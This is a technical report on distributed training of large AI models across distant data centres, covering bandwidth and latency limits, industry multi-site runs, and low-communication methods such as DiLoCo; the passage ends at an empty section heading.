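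Epoch AI's design therefore depends on a dedicated network. *GeoPipe* (2025), which proposes a way to run a pipeline across sites, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks impractical. Its test network had a bandwidth of 3.2 terabits per second over 120 kilometres. At that speed, each exchange in Epoch AI's design would take six minutes.

### Why estimates of the effect of distance disagree

Patel and colleagues put the round-trip delay between the US coasts at 43 milliseconds and thought it would be hard to overcome in synchronous training. In Epoch AI's design, that delay would take up less than 1 per cent of the time per batch.

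Other results for the same distance differ even more. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated training GPT-3 on 8,192 GPUs split between two sites. When the sites were up to 10 kilometres apart, the data exchange between them overlapped almost completely with calculation. At 1,000 kilometres, training on H100s took about 26 times as long as with adjacent sites. But NVIDIA kept more than 96 per cent of single-site speed when it trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two real sites about 1,000 kilometres apart.

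The main difference is how often latency makes the chips wait. In the simulation, the sites combined the gradients of each layer separately, in messages so small that latency accounted for most of the time each one took. NVIDIA's software first combined the gradients within each site, then sent the result over the long link in chunks while the chips continued to calculate.

The synchronisation condition includes latency only once, so it describes a system like NVIDIA's. If the 10-gigawatt run needed 100 exchanges per batch, one after another, latency alone would take 2.5 seconds, more than half the time per batch.

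Papavasileiou and colleagues also found that A100s slowed down by only a factor of four at 1,000 kilometres. These chips take longer over each calculation, so more of the communication delay overlaps with computation. A developer that adds enough of the slower chips to match the faster cluster loses this advantage, because both clusters then take the same time per batch.

### Objections to the design

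Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus as long as they can get enough power there, partly because every link between sites is another thing that can fail. A single break in the ring would do little harm. The sites would still be connected in a line, each link would carry about the same amount of data as before, and latency would at most double to about 50 milliseconds. A second break would split the sites into two groups that couldn't communicate with each other.

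Checkpointing, scheduling and synchronisation are also more complicated in a run over many sites. The developer has to find skilled workers and materials in 23 places, deal with different local rules and get permits for fibre that crosses state lines. Epoch AI replies that smaller sites are easier to power, because they can use spare grid capacity and utilities are more willing to supply them. The developer can also add sites later, or give a site a smaller share of the batch when its grid is under strain.

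The hardest objection to answer is that future training methods may need much more communication. Any method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but the reverse is not true, so a company that builds 23 sites is betting that communication needs won't grow much. Epoch AI thinks current trends favour distant sites, especially the growth of reinforcement learning and synthetic data, but accepts that a new method could change this. The loss would be limited, since an average site alone could still complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times Grok 4's compute, in 100 days.

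Epoch AI concludes that companies will build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and will prefer several linked sites for clusters of more than 10 gigawatts.

### Assumptions that nobody has tested at this size

Epoch AI treats coordination within each site as a solved problem and assumes 30 per cent utilisation across 3.7 million GPUs. Li and colleagues describe Meta's training runs on about 100,000 GPUs spread across buildings, and treat runs on millions as a goal. Patel and colleagues describe a run at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which a few slightly slow chips held up all the others and utilisation fell from 40 to 30 per cent. In a run across 23 sites, slow chips at any one site could hold up the rest.

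Failures are a bigger uncertainty. At the rate Meta reported for Muse Wonder, 3.7 million GPUs would have an interruption every 46 seconds, or about once every ten batches. Meta and its partners report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that isolating failed copies of the model cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on effective training from 44 to 80 per cent. To reach 80 per cent with a failure every 46 seconds, the whole run could lose only about 9 seconds per failure. Isolation would therefore have to leave the other copies almost unaffected by most failures.

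Lost data could also make the long links slower than the formula predicts. Epoch AI allows for about one transmission error per exchange, which adds only a millisecond because the network resends just the damaged part. Li and colleagues report that Meta loses packets, the small units in which networks send data, more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building. They also simulated a common protocol that resends everything from the lost packet onward. With 0.02 per cent of packets lost, each step took 30 per cent longer when the delay on a link rose from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond, which is about the average between neighbouring sites in Epoch AI's ring. In a similar simulation without losses, the increase was only 7 per cent.

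*I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (Gherghescu, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in a design that splits 1.67 million GPUs between the US coasts. With at least 20 gigabits per second of long-distance capacity per GPU and no data loss, the GPUs had enough computation to stay busy throughout the 30-millisecond delay. When the network had to resend lost data, the extra 60-millisecond round trip left some GPUs waiting, especially with a sparse model, which has less computation to fill the time. The paper suggests sending redundant data with every transfer so that the receiving site can repair small losses without a resend.

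## How companies train across buildings and regions today

Companies already pretrain frontier models in several buildings at once, but judging by published figures, those buildings are close together. Meta's seem to be about 10 kilometres apart, whereas neighbouring sites in Epoch AI's 23-site design are about 200 kilometres apart. NVIDIA has tested training over 1,000 kilometres with a few thousand GPUs, and Microsoft has built a network meant for much larger runs over a similar distance.

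### Meta's runs on 100,000 GPUs

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs in one building. For Llama 4 it used more than 100,000 across several buildings, and Li and colleagues report that Meta has run jobs of that size across buildings since.

In these jobs, 11.3 per cent of the traffic passes between buildings. The links between buildings are oversubscribed by 1:3 to 1:8, so the most heavily shared ones can carry an eighth (12.5 per cent) of what the chips could send, which is enough on average. Bursts could still overload them, but this seems to be rare. Meta's switches mark packets when a queue builds up, and they marked fewer than 0.01 per cent of the packets between buildings, compared with 0.05 per cent within buildings. Meta turns off the usual congestion control and relies instead on large switch buffers and its own communication software.

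Ninety-nine per cent of packets arrive within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 microseconds between buildings. Light travels 17 kilometres through fibre in 85 microseconds, so the buildings can't be much farther apart than that. If switches and other equipment account for 40 of those microseconds, as they seem to inside a building, the distance is about 9 kilometres. Li and colleagues use 10 kilometres as the default distance in their simulations.

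Meta trained its newer Muse Wonder models on the first phase of its Prometheus cluster. According to Lee and colleagues, the cluster's GPUs are spread across conventional data centres, AI-optimised buildings and "rapid deployment structures", connected by miles of fibre. The Muse Wonder run could have been larger than the Llama 4 run, but it may have used only some of the cluster's hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

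### Google and OpenAI

Google was training across data centres before Meta. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes how Google trained the largest model, Gemini Ultra, on groups of TPUs called SuperPods in several data centres. Each SuperPod split the model among its own chips, and Google used data parallelism across SuperPods. Google found its existing network fast enough to combine gradients at every step.

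Google used the same approach for Gemini 2.5, with pods of 8,960 newer TPUs. Even two pods would have about 18,000 chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, which gives a rough idea of its size. Meta reported one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours for Muse Wonder. At that rate, two interruptions an hour would mean about 94,000 chips. This is only an order-of-magnitude guess, because TPUs may fail more or less often than Meta's GPUs.

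OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. These runs show that synchronous training works across separate data centres. The exact distances between the sites are not public, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). The sites could be on one campus or hundreds of kilometres apart.

### The network that joins Prometheus's buildings

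In February 2026 Meta described backend aggregation, the network design that links the parts of Prometheus. Each building's network connects to a layer of very large switches, which connect to their counterparts elsewhere. Meta gives 16 to 48 petabits per second as an example of the capacity between two regions. With ports of 800 gigabits per second, that takes 20,000 to 60,000 ports at each end.

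Meta's figures of 16 to 48 petabits per second are 2.7 to 8 times the 6 petabits per second that Epoch AI's design assumes between neighbouring sites. Sending the design's gradient of 1.15 petabits would take 24 to 72 milliseconds at Meta's speeds, compared with 192 at Epoch AI's. If Meta's figures are totals for both directions, the capacity is still 8 to 24 petabits per second each way. Meta's typical oversubscription between a building and the aggregation layer is about 4.5:1, similar to the ratio of about 4:1 implied by Epoch AI's design.

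It therefore seems reasonable to assume that a large company can build six petabits per second of capacity. It is less clear whether any company has done so over 200 kilometres, because Meta gives its capacities without distances and describes Prometheus as several buildings within one larger region.

Longer links also require different equipment. When a switch is about to run out of memory, it can signal the sender to pause, but data already in the fibre keeps arriving. On a 200-kilometre link, the signal takes a millisecond to reach the sender, and the last data takes another millisecond to arrive. A port receiving 800 gigabits per second would have to store 200 megabytes in that time. Meta therefore uses switches with deep buffers for the long links. It also tries to keep the links between each building and the aggregation layer short, because some switches inside the buildings have little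 spare memory.

### Splitting the data or splitting the layers

The bandwidth between sites affects how a developer should divide the model. Meta's production jobs use data parallelism between buildings and also shard the model across them, so both parameters and gradients cross the links. The main alternative is pipeline parallelism, which puts some layers in one building and the rest in another. Li and colleagues found that splitting the data is better for dense models, while splitting the layers is better for models with many experts.

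The reason is the amount of data that has to cross. Leaving out factors that depend on how chips inside a building share the work, the amounts per step are roughly:

splitting layers: H × tokens × crossings

splitting data, dense model: 4H² + 3 × H × F, for each layer

splitting data, sparse model: 4H² + 3 × H × Fₑ × E, for each layer

H is the number of values that represent one token inside the model, F and Fₑ are the sizes of a dense feed-forward block and a single expert, and E is the number of experts. Traffic depends on the number of tokens processed when a developer splits the layers into a pipeline, and on the number of parameters when it splits the data. Going from 16 experts to 128 makes the last term eight times as large, but pipeline traffic stays the same because each token still has H values.

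Li and colleagues tested this on real GPUs. They built a testbed from clusters of H100s and switched off some of the links between them to imitate a busier network. The oversubscription between two clusters was 1:1.33 with all 48 links, 1:4 with 16 and 1:16 with four. They trained a sparse model with 40 billion parameters on 128 GPUs in this testbed, and a dense model with 17 billion parameters on a separate research cluster of 64 GPUs, where they limited the bandwidth in software.

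For the dense model, splitting the data and splitting the layers performed about equally until the oversubscription reached 1:4. At 1:16, splitting the data gave a 28 per cent speed-up over splitting the layers. For the sparse model, splitting the layers was better beyond 1:4, and its advantage grew with the number of experts.

The rule for dense models holds only when the batch is large. At 1:16 or any other ratio, a smaller batch has fewer tokens, which reduces pipeline traffic but not the size of the gradient. In the dense experiment, splitting the data was faster with 176 text sequences per batch, the two methods were about equal with 88, and splitting the layers was faster with fewer than 88.

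Frontier models now tend to be sparse, which favours pipeline training, where the model's layers are split between sites, when bandwidth between those sites is scarce. But the pipeline sends data between sites far more often than splitting the training data does, so delays and lost packets can slow it more. In Li and colleagues' simulation of a dense model on a network that loses packets, raising the delay to 1 millisecond lengthened each step by 30 per cent when the data was split between buildings and by 93 per cent when the layers were split. Delay affected the pipeline less for sparse models, because an expert layer takes longer to compute and more of the delay overlaps with that work.

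But data parallelism isn't always the safer choice over long distances. In another simulation, 1,024 copies of the model or its parts combined their results in 62 operations per step. At a delay of 1 millisecond, splitting the data became much slower than splitting the layers, because each message was so small that delay took up most of its transfer time. Papavasileiou and colleagues' simulation had the same problem at 1,000 kilometres.

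The choice between the two methods matters less if the links are as fast as in Epoch AI's design, because the methods performed similarly in the experiments at 1:4. A developer with less fibre would have to choose more carefully.

### How much better settings could help

Li and colleagues also wrote a program, ScaleAcross Explorer, that searches for the fastest way to divide a job. The search covers the size of each pipeline stage, the order in which chips process their work and whether to split data or layers between buildings. The researchers compared the program with Meta's production settings, which engineers had tuned by hand, and with Sailor, an earlier program for training across regions.

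| Job | GPUs | Step time saved against Meta's settings | Step time saved against Sailor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 40 billion parameters, clusters 10 km apart | 128 | 9–54% | 23–38% |
| Dense, 17 billion parameters, research cluster | 64 | 0–65% | 16–26% |
| Dense production job, simulated | 100,000 | 1–8% | 57–62% |

A 65 per cent saving makes a step 2.8 times as fast. The largest savings come from small tests with heavily oversubscribed links, conditions the production settings were not designed for. In the dense test, the batch was small enough that splitting the layers was faster, so part of the program's gain came from dropping Meta's usual arrangement.

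The last row is the most relevant to how far a frontier run can spread. Meta already split the data between buildings, and the program found no better way to divide the work between them. It saved up to 8 per cent by using fewer pipeline stages inside each building, which left GPUs idle for less time at the start of each step. At a delay of 1 millisecond, the saving fell to 1 per cent. The large advantage over Sailor is weak evidence about the effect of distance, because Sailor can't divide long texts among chips and had to use a much less efficient method.

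All of these changes leave the mathematics of training the same as at a single site. Li and colleagues excluded methods that combine results less often, partly because changing the learning process would make it harder for Meta's researchers to work out why a run went wrong.

### Tests over hundreds of kilometres

Meta's testbed includes spools with up to 500 kilometres of fibre, which Li and colleagues used to time messages between GPUs. In nearly all cases, the time to send a message grew in proportion to the distance, so the delay was predictable. The training comparison in the first row of the table covered only 10 kilometres.

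Long links need large messages, though. A single message's transfer rate can't exceed its size divided by the delay. Over 500 kilometres the delay is 2.5 milliseconds, which limits an 8-megabyte message to 3.2 gigabytes per second, while a 400-gigabit-per-second network card can send 50 gigabytes per second. Messages of 256 megabytes or more avoid this limit, but when 16 GPUs exchanged 2 gigabytes at a time over more than 100 kilometres, the engineers had to adjust the software by hand.

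Some standard techniques also stop working well. Data centres often spread the packets of one message over many routes, which avoids traffic jams but means that packets arrive out of order. A network card has to keep track of every packet on its way, and one common model can track 512 packets per connection. At 4 kilobytes each, that is 2 megabytes:

2 megabytes / 1 millisecond = 16 gigabits per second

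A connection with a delay of 1 millisecond, or about 200 kilometres of fibre, can use only 4 per cent of the bandwidth of a 400-gigabit network card. In simulations with a delay of 50 microseconds, spreading packets over many routes worked better than keeping each connection on one route. At 1 millisecond, it was up to 11 per cent slower unless each pair of GPUs opened more than four connections. Companies can fix problems like this, but they will run into them if they extend their existing networks to distant sites.

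NVIDIA has tested a complete training setup over a longer distance, using its 340-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4. It trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. Utilisation was 51 per cent on one site and 49 per cent on two, and NVIDIA's figure of more than 96 per cent is the ratio of the second to the first. Because the total number of GPUs stayed the same, the comparison isolates the effect of distance.

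The round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice what light needs for 2,000 kilometres of fibre, because cables don't run in straight lines and equipment along the route adds delay. A similar doubling would raise the latency of Epoch AI's ring from about 25 to 50 milliseconds, still only 1 per cent of the time per batch.

NVIDIA sells the hardware and publishes the software it was testing, so it had good reason to choose favourable conditions. Nemotron-4 is a dense model, the kind that suits data parallelism between sites. The test was also small by frontier standards. If the GPUs were H100s, they would have needed about five months to match GPT-4's training compute. A run on 100,000 GPUs would involve about 33 times as many chips, any of which could fail or fall behind.

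Palak, Reddy and colleagues (2024), at Microsoft's research arm, got a far worse result in *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training*. They used six A100 GPUs and added artificial delays between them. At a delay of 40 milliseconds, data parallelism was more than 15 times slower than in one data centre, and the GPUs spent over 90 per cent of their time communicating. This was because the software opened only one ordinary internet-style connection between each pair of machines, which carried just 293 megabits per second at that delay. A frontier developer can avoid this limit.

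Opening several connections raised the speed to 5 gigabits per second. This change and better pipeline scheduling made training up to 17 times faster than with existing methods. Palak and colleagues also point out that a small second site may not be worth using, because adding 10 distant GPUs to 1,000 local ones can slow the whole run, whereas adding another 1,000 can speed it up.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

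Microsoft is building for distances similar to that in NVIDIA's test, but with far more chips. Its Fairwater data centres are in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. Each site connects its GPUs in a single network that can hold hundreds of thousands. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated fibre network, the AI WAN, that connects the sites to each other and to older AI clusters.

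Microsoft chose distant sites because of land and power. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, argues that the largest models will need several data centres and that developers will have to train across regions. He adds that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft says the network is meant to finish training in weeks instead of months, but the announcement does not name a model that has trained across both sites.

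Microsoft has had little time to train a model across its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, but the first Wisconsin data centre was finished only in June 2026 (WisBusiness, *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant*, 2026). The network also has uses that strain it less. Microsoft mentions reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and synthetic data, and wants to move jobs between sites to keep GPUs busy.

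It is hard to tell whether the AI WAN could carry a very large pretraining run. Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the network supported up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of the speed of one link in Epoch AI's design. At that speed, exchanging the design's gradient would take 2.9 seconds out of every 4.8. A smaller or less sparse model would be easier to train over the network.

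In November 2025 Microsoft reported that it had added more than 120,000 miles of fibre in a year. Companies usually count each strand in a cable separately, and counted that way, Epoch AI's ring would need about 700,000 miles. Microsoft's addition is therefore about a sixth of that, spread over a network that covers the whole United States.

### Late 2026

Limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centres, and Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions, according to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026). Marvell, which makes networking chips, wants to link data centres thousands of kilometres apart so that cloud companies can pool their computing power. As of June, it planned to send customers samples of the necessary parts later in the year, according to *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected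 data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers* (Shilov, 2026).

Some networks already extend beyond a single campus. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026) write in *OCP Summit 2026* that Meta has built regional backbones for longer distances than those within its multi-site clusters. Smaller companies are linking sites as well. DriveNets, which sold WhiteFiber its network, reports in *Scale-across AI* that WhiteFiber joined two data centres 83 kilometres apart into one logical cluster. Such a cluster appears to its software as one machine, but it can still run most jobs at a single site.

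Of Meta, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, Meta has publicly stated the largest scale for a frontier pretraining run that combines gradients at every step, at 100,000 or more GPUs. The delays between its buildings suggest they are about 10 kilometres apart. The longest stated distance is NVIDIA's 1,000 kilometres, but that was a test with 3,072 GPUs. Google and OpenAI may have done frontier runs across longer distances than Meta, since the distances between their sites are unknown.

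## Training methods that exchange data rarely

Meta, Google and NVIDIA combined gradients at every step in their runs across buildings and regions, so they needed very fast links. A developer with slower links can train separately at each site for many steps and combine the results only occasionally. This low-communication training needs far less bandwidth, but it changes how the model learns, and the same training compute may produce a worse model.

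### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method, DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"), comes from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divide training into rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps on its own share of the data. Inside a site, the chips still combine gradients at every step.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the round began and sends these changes to the other sites.
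4. The sites average the changes.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the parameters from the start of the round. All sites adopt the result and begin the next round.

The outer optimiser has momentum, which means that it also carries on some way in the direction of earlier rounds. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, write the update in two lines, here with the original DiLoCo settings:

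v_new = w + 0.7 × average change

w_new = v_new + 0.9 × (v_new − v_old)

Here w is the shared value of a parameter and v is its value before momentum. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and in the first round one site moves it to 1.10 and the other to 1.06. The average change is 0.08, so v_new is 1.056 and w_new is about 1.106, slightly farther than either site moved it.

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight workers that each stood in for a site and exchanged changes to the model every 500 steps. Perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better), was 15.02 with DiLoCo and 15.30 with standard training that used the same compute but exchanged data at every step.

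### How much bandwidth it saves

One exchange in DiLoCo is as large as one in standard training, because both contain one number per parameter. Prime Intellect's *State-of-the-Art in Globally-Distributed Training* (2024) gives the example of a model with a billion parameters, whose gradient takes up 2 gigabytes. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, sending it takes 16 seconds. If the sites exchange changes only every 500 steps, the average is

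16 seconds / 500 = 0.032 seconds per step

The average bandwidth therefore falls by a factor of H. In Epoch AI's 23-site, 10-gigawatt design, each gradient exchange over a link as fast as Microsoft's AI WAN would take 2.9 seconds out of every 4.8. With H = 100, it would take 2.9 seconds out of every 480. By the synchronisation condition, links of about 48 terabits per second would be enough to keep the slowdown to 5 per cent at this value of H, compared with the 6 petabits per second in the design.

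However, the bandwidth a link needs doesn't always fall by the full factor of H. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated training a 405-billion-parameter model with 26-second steps. The table shows the bandwidth needed between sites for the chips to spend a given share of their time calculating.

| Method | 50% of time calculating | 95% of time calculating |
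|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 126.5 Gbit/s | 323.8 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 10 | 19.3 Gbit/s | 184.2 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 100 | 2.0 Gbit/s | 33.9 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo, H = 300 | 0.7 Gbit/s | 13.3 Gbit/s |

With H = 100, the required bandwidth falls by a factor of 63 in the first column but by less than 10 in the second. Standard training can overlap most of each exchange with the backward pass, but in plain DiLoCo the chips have to stop at the end of each round because the next round starts from the merged parameters. The link is then idle for most of the round and overloaded at the end.

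### What Streaming DiLoCo adds

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, make three changes to deal with this.

The sites exchange a few layers at a time on a staggered schedule. Splitting 24 layers into groups of three cuts the peak load on the link by a factor of eight, although the total data exchanged stays the same.

Second, the chips keep training while the data travels. When the merged layers arrive, each site blends them with its own newer version. In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, overlapping an exchange with up to 10 steps of training raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent. The researchers recommend at most five steps, because longer overlaps save little extra time.

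Third, the sites send each change as a 4-bit number but add the changes up in 32-bit precision, so the rounding errors don't accumulate.

The table compares the full method, with H = 100 and two copies, to standard training for a billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens.

| | Standard training | Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchanged between sites | 4,418 TB | 11 TB |
| Training time with unlimited bandwidth | 6.75 hours | 6.75 hours |
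| Training time at 1 Gbit/s | 1,097 hours | 8.75 hours |
| Final loss | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The amount of data exchanged falls by a factor of 400, as expected from exchanging it a hundredth as often and shortening each number from 16 bits to 4.

Streaming also reduces the need for high-bandwidth memory. Plain DiLoCo needs two thirds more memory than standard training, because each site stores the shared parameters and the outer optimiser's records alongside its own copy. With streaming, a site can keep most of this in ordinary computer memory and load only the layers it is about to merge. Douillard and colleagues calculate that a 100-billion-parameter model would then need only 2 per cent more high-bandwidth memory than in standard training. This would matter most to a developer whose chips are short of such memory, as Huawei's are.

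The three changes seem to depend on each other. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes an attempt to use the overlap without splitting the model into groups of layers. Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down after about 900 steps, or after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper.

A newer version lets sites train without keeping pace with each other. Douillard (2026) describes it as dividing a run into "islands" of compute, so that a disruption in one does not spread to the others. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a small central program merges the islands' changes once a minimum number have reported, and gives more weight to islands that have processed more tokens. Under heavy simulated failures, goodput was 88 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for a form of data parallelism that can also continue with fewer machines.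 The resulting models had up to 9 billion parameters and were about as good as those from standard training. They included mixture-of-experts models, for which exchanging gradients is especially demanding.

### How much worse the model gets

While the sites train alone, the parameters of their copies drift apart because each copy learns from different text. The average of two good sets of parameters is not necessarily as good as either. A larger H gives the copies more time to drift. In the 2023 experiments, raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased perplexity by 2.9 per cent.

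Charles and colleagues measured how the penalty depends on model size and the number of copies. They trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, mostly with H = 30, and gave each method the same amount of data. For models with up to 2.4 billion parameters, they tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each method. The table shows DiLoCo's loss relative to standard training.

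| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These percentages look small, but a lot of compute goes into reducing the loss by 1 per cent. In this study, the loss of standard training fell with the 0.0953 power of model size. With 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so

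compute needed to make up the penalty = (loss ratio)^(2 / 0.0953) ≈ (loss ratio)²¹

Making up for a 1 per cent higher loss therefore takes about 23 per cent more compute. To match standard training, eight copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model would need about 25 per cent more compute, and four copies of the 10-billion-parameter model would need about 6 per cent more.

The penalty shrinks as models grow, but perhaps not indefinitely. For four copies, the reported losses imply a penalty of 0.26 per cent at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27 per cent at 4 billion and 0.29 per cent at 10 billion. The improvement may have stopped because Charles and colleagues did not tune the two largest models individually and instead used settings predicted from the smaller ones. Applying these results to a frontier run would also be a long extrapolation, since their largest model took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP,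 some 40,000 times less than Grok 4.

DiLoCo with one copy of the model exchanges nothing between sites, yet it beat standard training at every model size. The gain comes from the outer optimiser, which a developer with a single site could also use. Comparing several copies with one copy, rather than with standard training, isolates the effect of splitting the run. At 10 billion parameters, two copies did as well as one, and four copies had a loss about 0.5 per cent higher, equivalent to needing about 10 per cent more compute.

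DiLoCo also works well with larger batches, which allow a run to use more chips. According to the study's fitted formulas, the best batch size for a 10-billion-parameter model is about 3 times as large with two copies as in standard training, and about 4.6 times as large with four. With four copies, each site's share of the batch is slightly larger than the best batch for standard training, so adding sites can shorten the run.

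Adding more sites may improve a model very little. In the 2023 experiments, each worker trained for a fixed number of steps, so more workers meant more total compute. Going from 8 workers to 64 used eight times the compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

### Two long-distance runs in 2026

Two recent runs over intercontinental distances gave very different results.

The AI company Core Automation trained a model with about 32 billion parameters on two clusters 9,000 miles apart, linked at 25 gigabits per second. It reported about 1 per cent lower bits per byte than with standard training. Bits per byte is the model's loss expressed as the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

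Palanciyan and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on up to three public supercomputers: Snellius in the Netherlands, LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States. The model reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a run at a single site.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so taking logarithms puts both results on the same scale:

ln 34.7 / ln 28.2 = 3.547 / 3.339 ≈ 1.06

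| | Core Automation | Three supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | About 32 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Greatest distance between sites | 14,500 km | 7,400 km |
| Loss compared with standard training | About 1% lower | About 6% higher |

By the same rule, a 6 per cent higher loss corresponds to needing about 3.5 times the compute. This estimate is very rough because the model trained on only about 6.5 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

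The run with the more distant sites did better, so distance can't explain the difference. At 25 gigabits per second, sending 32 billion 16-bit numbers takes about 20 seconds, while the delay in the fibre is less than a tenth of a second. A 20-second transfer at every step would severely slow training, but with an exchange every 100 steps, the transfer time averages 0.2 seconds per step.

Model size probably explains only a little of the supercomputer run's poor result. Charles and colleagues trained a model of close to the same size, 550 million parameters, and found much smaller penalties of 0.2 per cent with two copies and 0.7 per cent with four.

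The training settings are a more likely cause of the gap. Palanciyan and colleagues gave the distributed and single-site runs the same number of steps and the same total batch size, about 200,000 tokens. They say the gap follows from this design, and point out that an earlier study in which distributed training did better had let it take about eight times as many steps. Charles and colleagues instead let each method use its own best batch size and learning rate, and DiLoCo's best batches were larger. Settings clearly mattered in the supercomputer experiment. A higher learning rate alone improved the single-site perplexity from 28.2 to 24.5, which on a logarithmic scale is two thirds as large as the gap between the single-site and three-site runs.

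The experiment also does not show that a third site helped. The run with only LUMI and Snellius had a worse perplexity of 37.5, but part of the three-site run was ordinary single-site training, because LUMI and Frontier dropped out and Snellius continued alone.

Core Automation's improvement fits the scaling study better. The study's fitted curves predict that training with two copies of a 32-billion-parameter model would give a loss about 0.4 per cent lower than standard training. The outer optimiser can produce such a gain at a single site, so the result does not show that separating the clusters improved the model.

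The supercomputer run also shows that adding a second site can slow training. Training took 19 hours 48 minutes on LUMI and Snellius together, compared with 5 hours 41 minutes on Snellius alone. Snellius has H100s, while LUMI has older AMD chips. When both got the same amount of work per step, Snellius finished each round early and was idle 75 per cent of the time. Giving it five times as much work per step reduced this to 8 per cent. A developer that combines weaker chips at one site with better ones at another would need a similar adjustment.

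Exchanging the parameters and saving checkpoints took about 110 seconds per round, whatever the value of H. In a test with two groups of chips at LUMI, this took up 32 per cent of the time with H = 100, but 5.7 per cent with H = 1,000. Palanciyan and colleagues call the value of cross-site training "operational rather than competitive". Training across sites lets academic groups combine computing time that they could not have got at one facility.

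### Training over the ordinary internet

If a training run needs only a slow link, it could in principle use thousands of small computers connected over the ordinary internet. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth will not limit such projects any time soon, but it also thinks the projects are unlikely to gather enough chips to reach the frontier this decade.

As of December 2025, the largest of these pretraining runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. One of them was INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training. Its participants trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging their changes to the model as 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculates that using 4-bit numbers and sending only the most important quarter of the changes would allow a model eight times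 as large, which would need about 64 times the compute.

DiLoCo is also limited because every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. The company Pluralis instead splits the layers among participants and compresses the intermediate results they exchange by up to a factor of 100. It used this method to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Splitting the layers becomes more practical as models grow, because the arithmetic in a layer grows with the square of its width, while the data passed between layers grows only in proportion to the width.

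The penalty for using many copies could be large. Epoch AI estimates from the DiLoCo scaling study that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in compute. Since 10,000 is about 8 to the power of 4.4, training with 10,000 copies would need

1.5^4.4 ≈ 6 times the compute

At 2.4 billion parameters, the measured losses imply a factor closer to 1.36 for eight copies, which would give about 4 for 10,000 copies. Either way, the estimate extrapolates from 8 copies to 10,000 with no measurements in between.

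The compute used in internet training has grown by about 20× a year since 2020, compared with 5× a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, the thousandfold gap would close in about five years. To see how long the faster growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two existing networks:

- Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 100 days that would be about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as GPT-4.
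- The machines that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion. The same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI chips, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these, Epoch AI concludes that internet training runs could grow by another factor of 50 to 5,000, and that their current growth could last three to six years. That duration looks too long, because at 20× a year even a factor of 5,000 takes less than three years. By then, frontier training runs growing at 5× a year would reach about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still about 16 times the size of the Bitcoin-sized run.

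The largest companies have little reason to train this way, since they can afford more efficient data centres. But proposals to regulate AI by monitoring large data centres would miss models trained over the internet, so such rules would cover less as those models get larger.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

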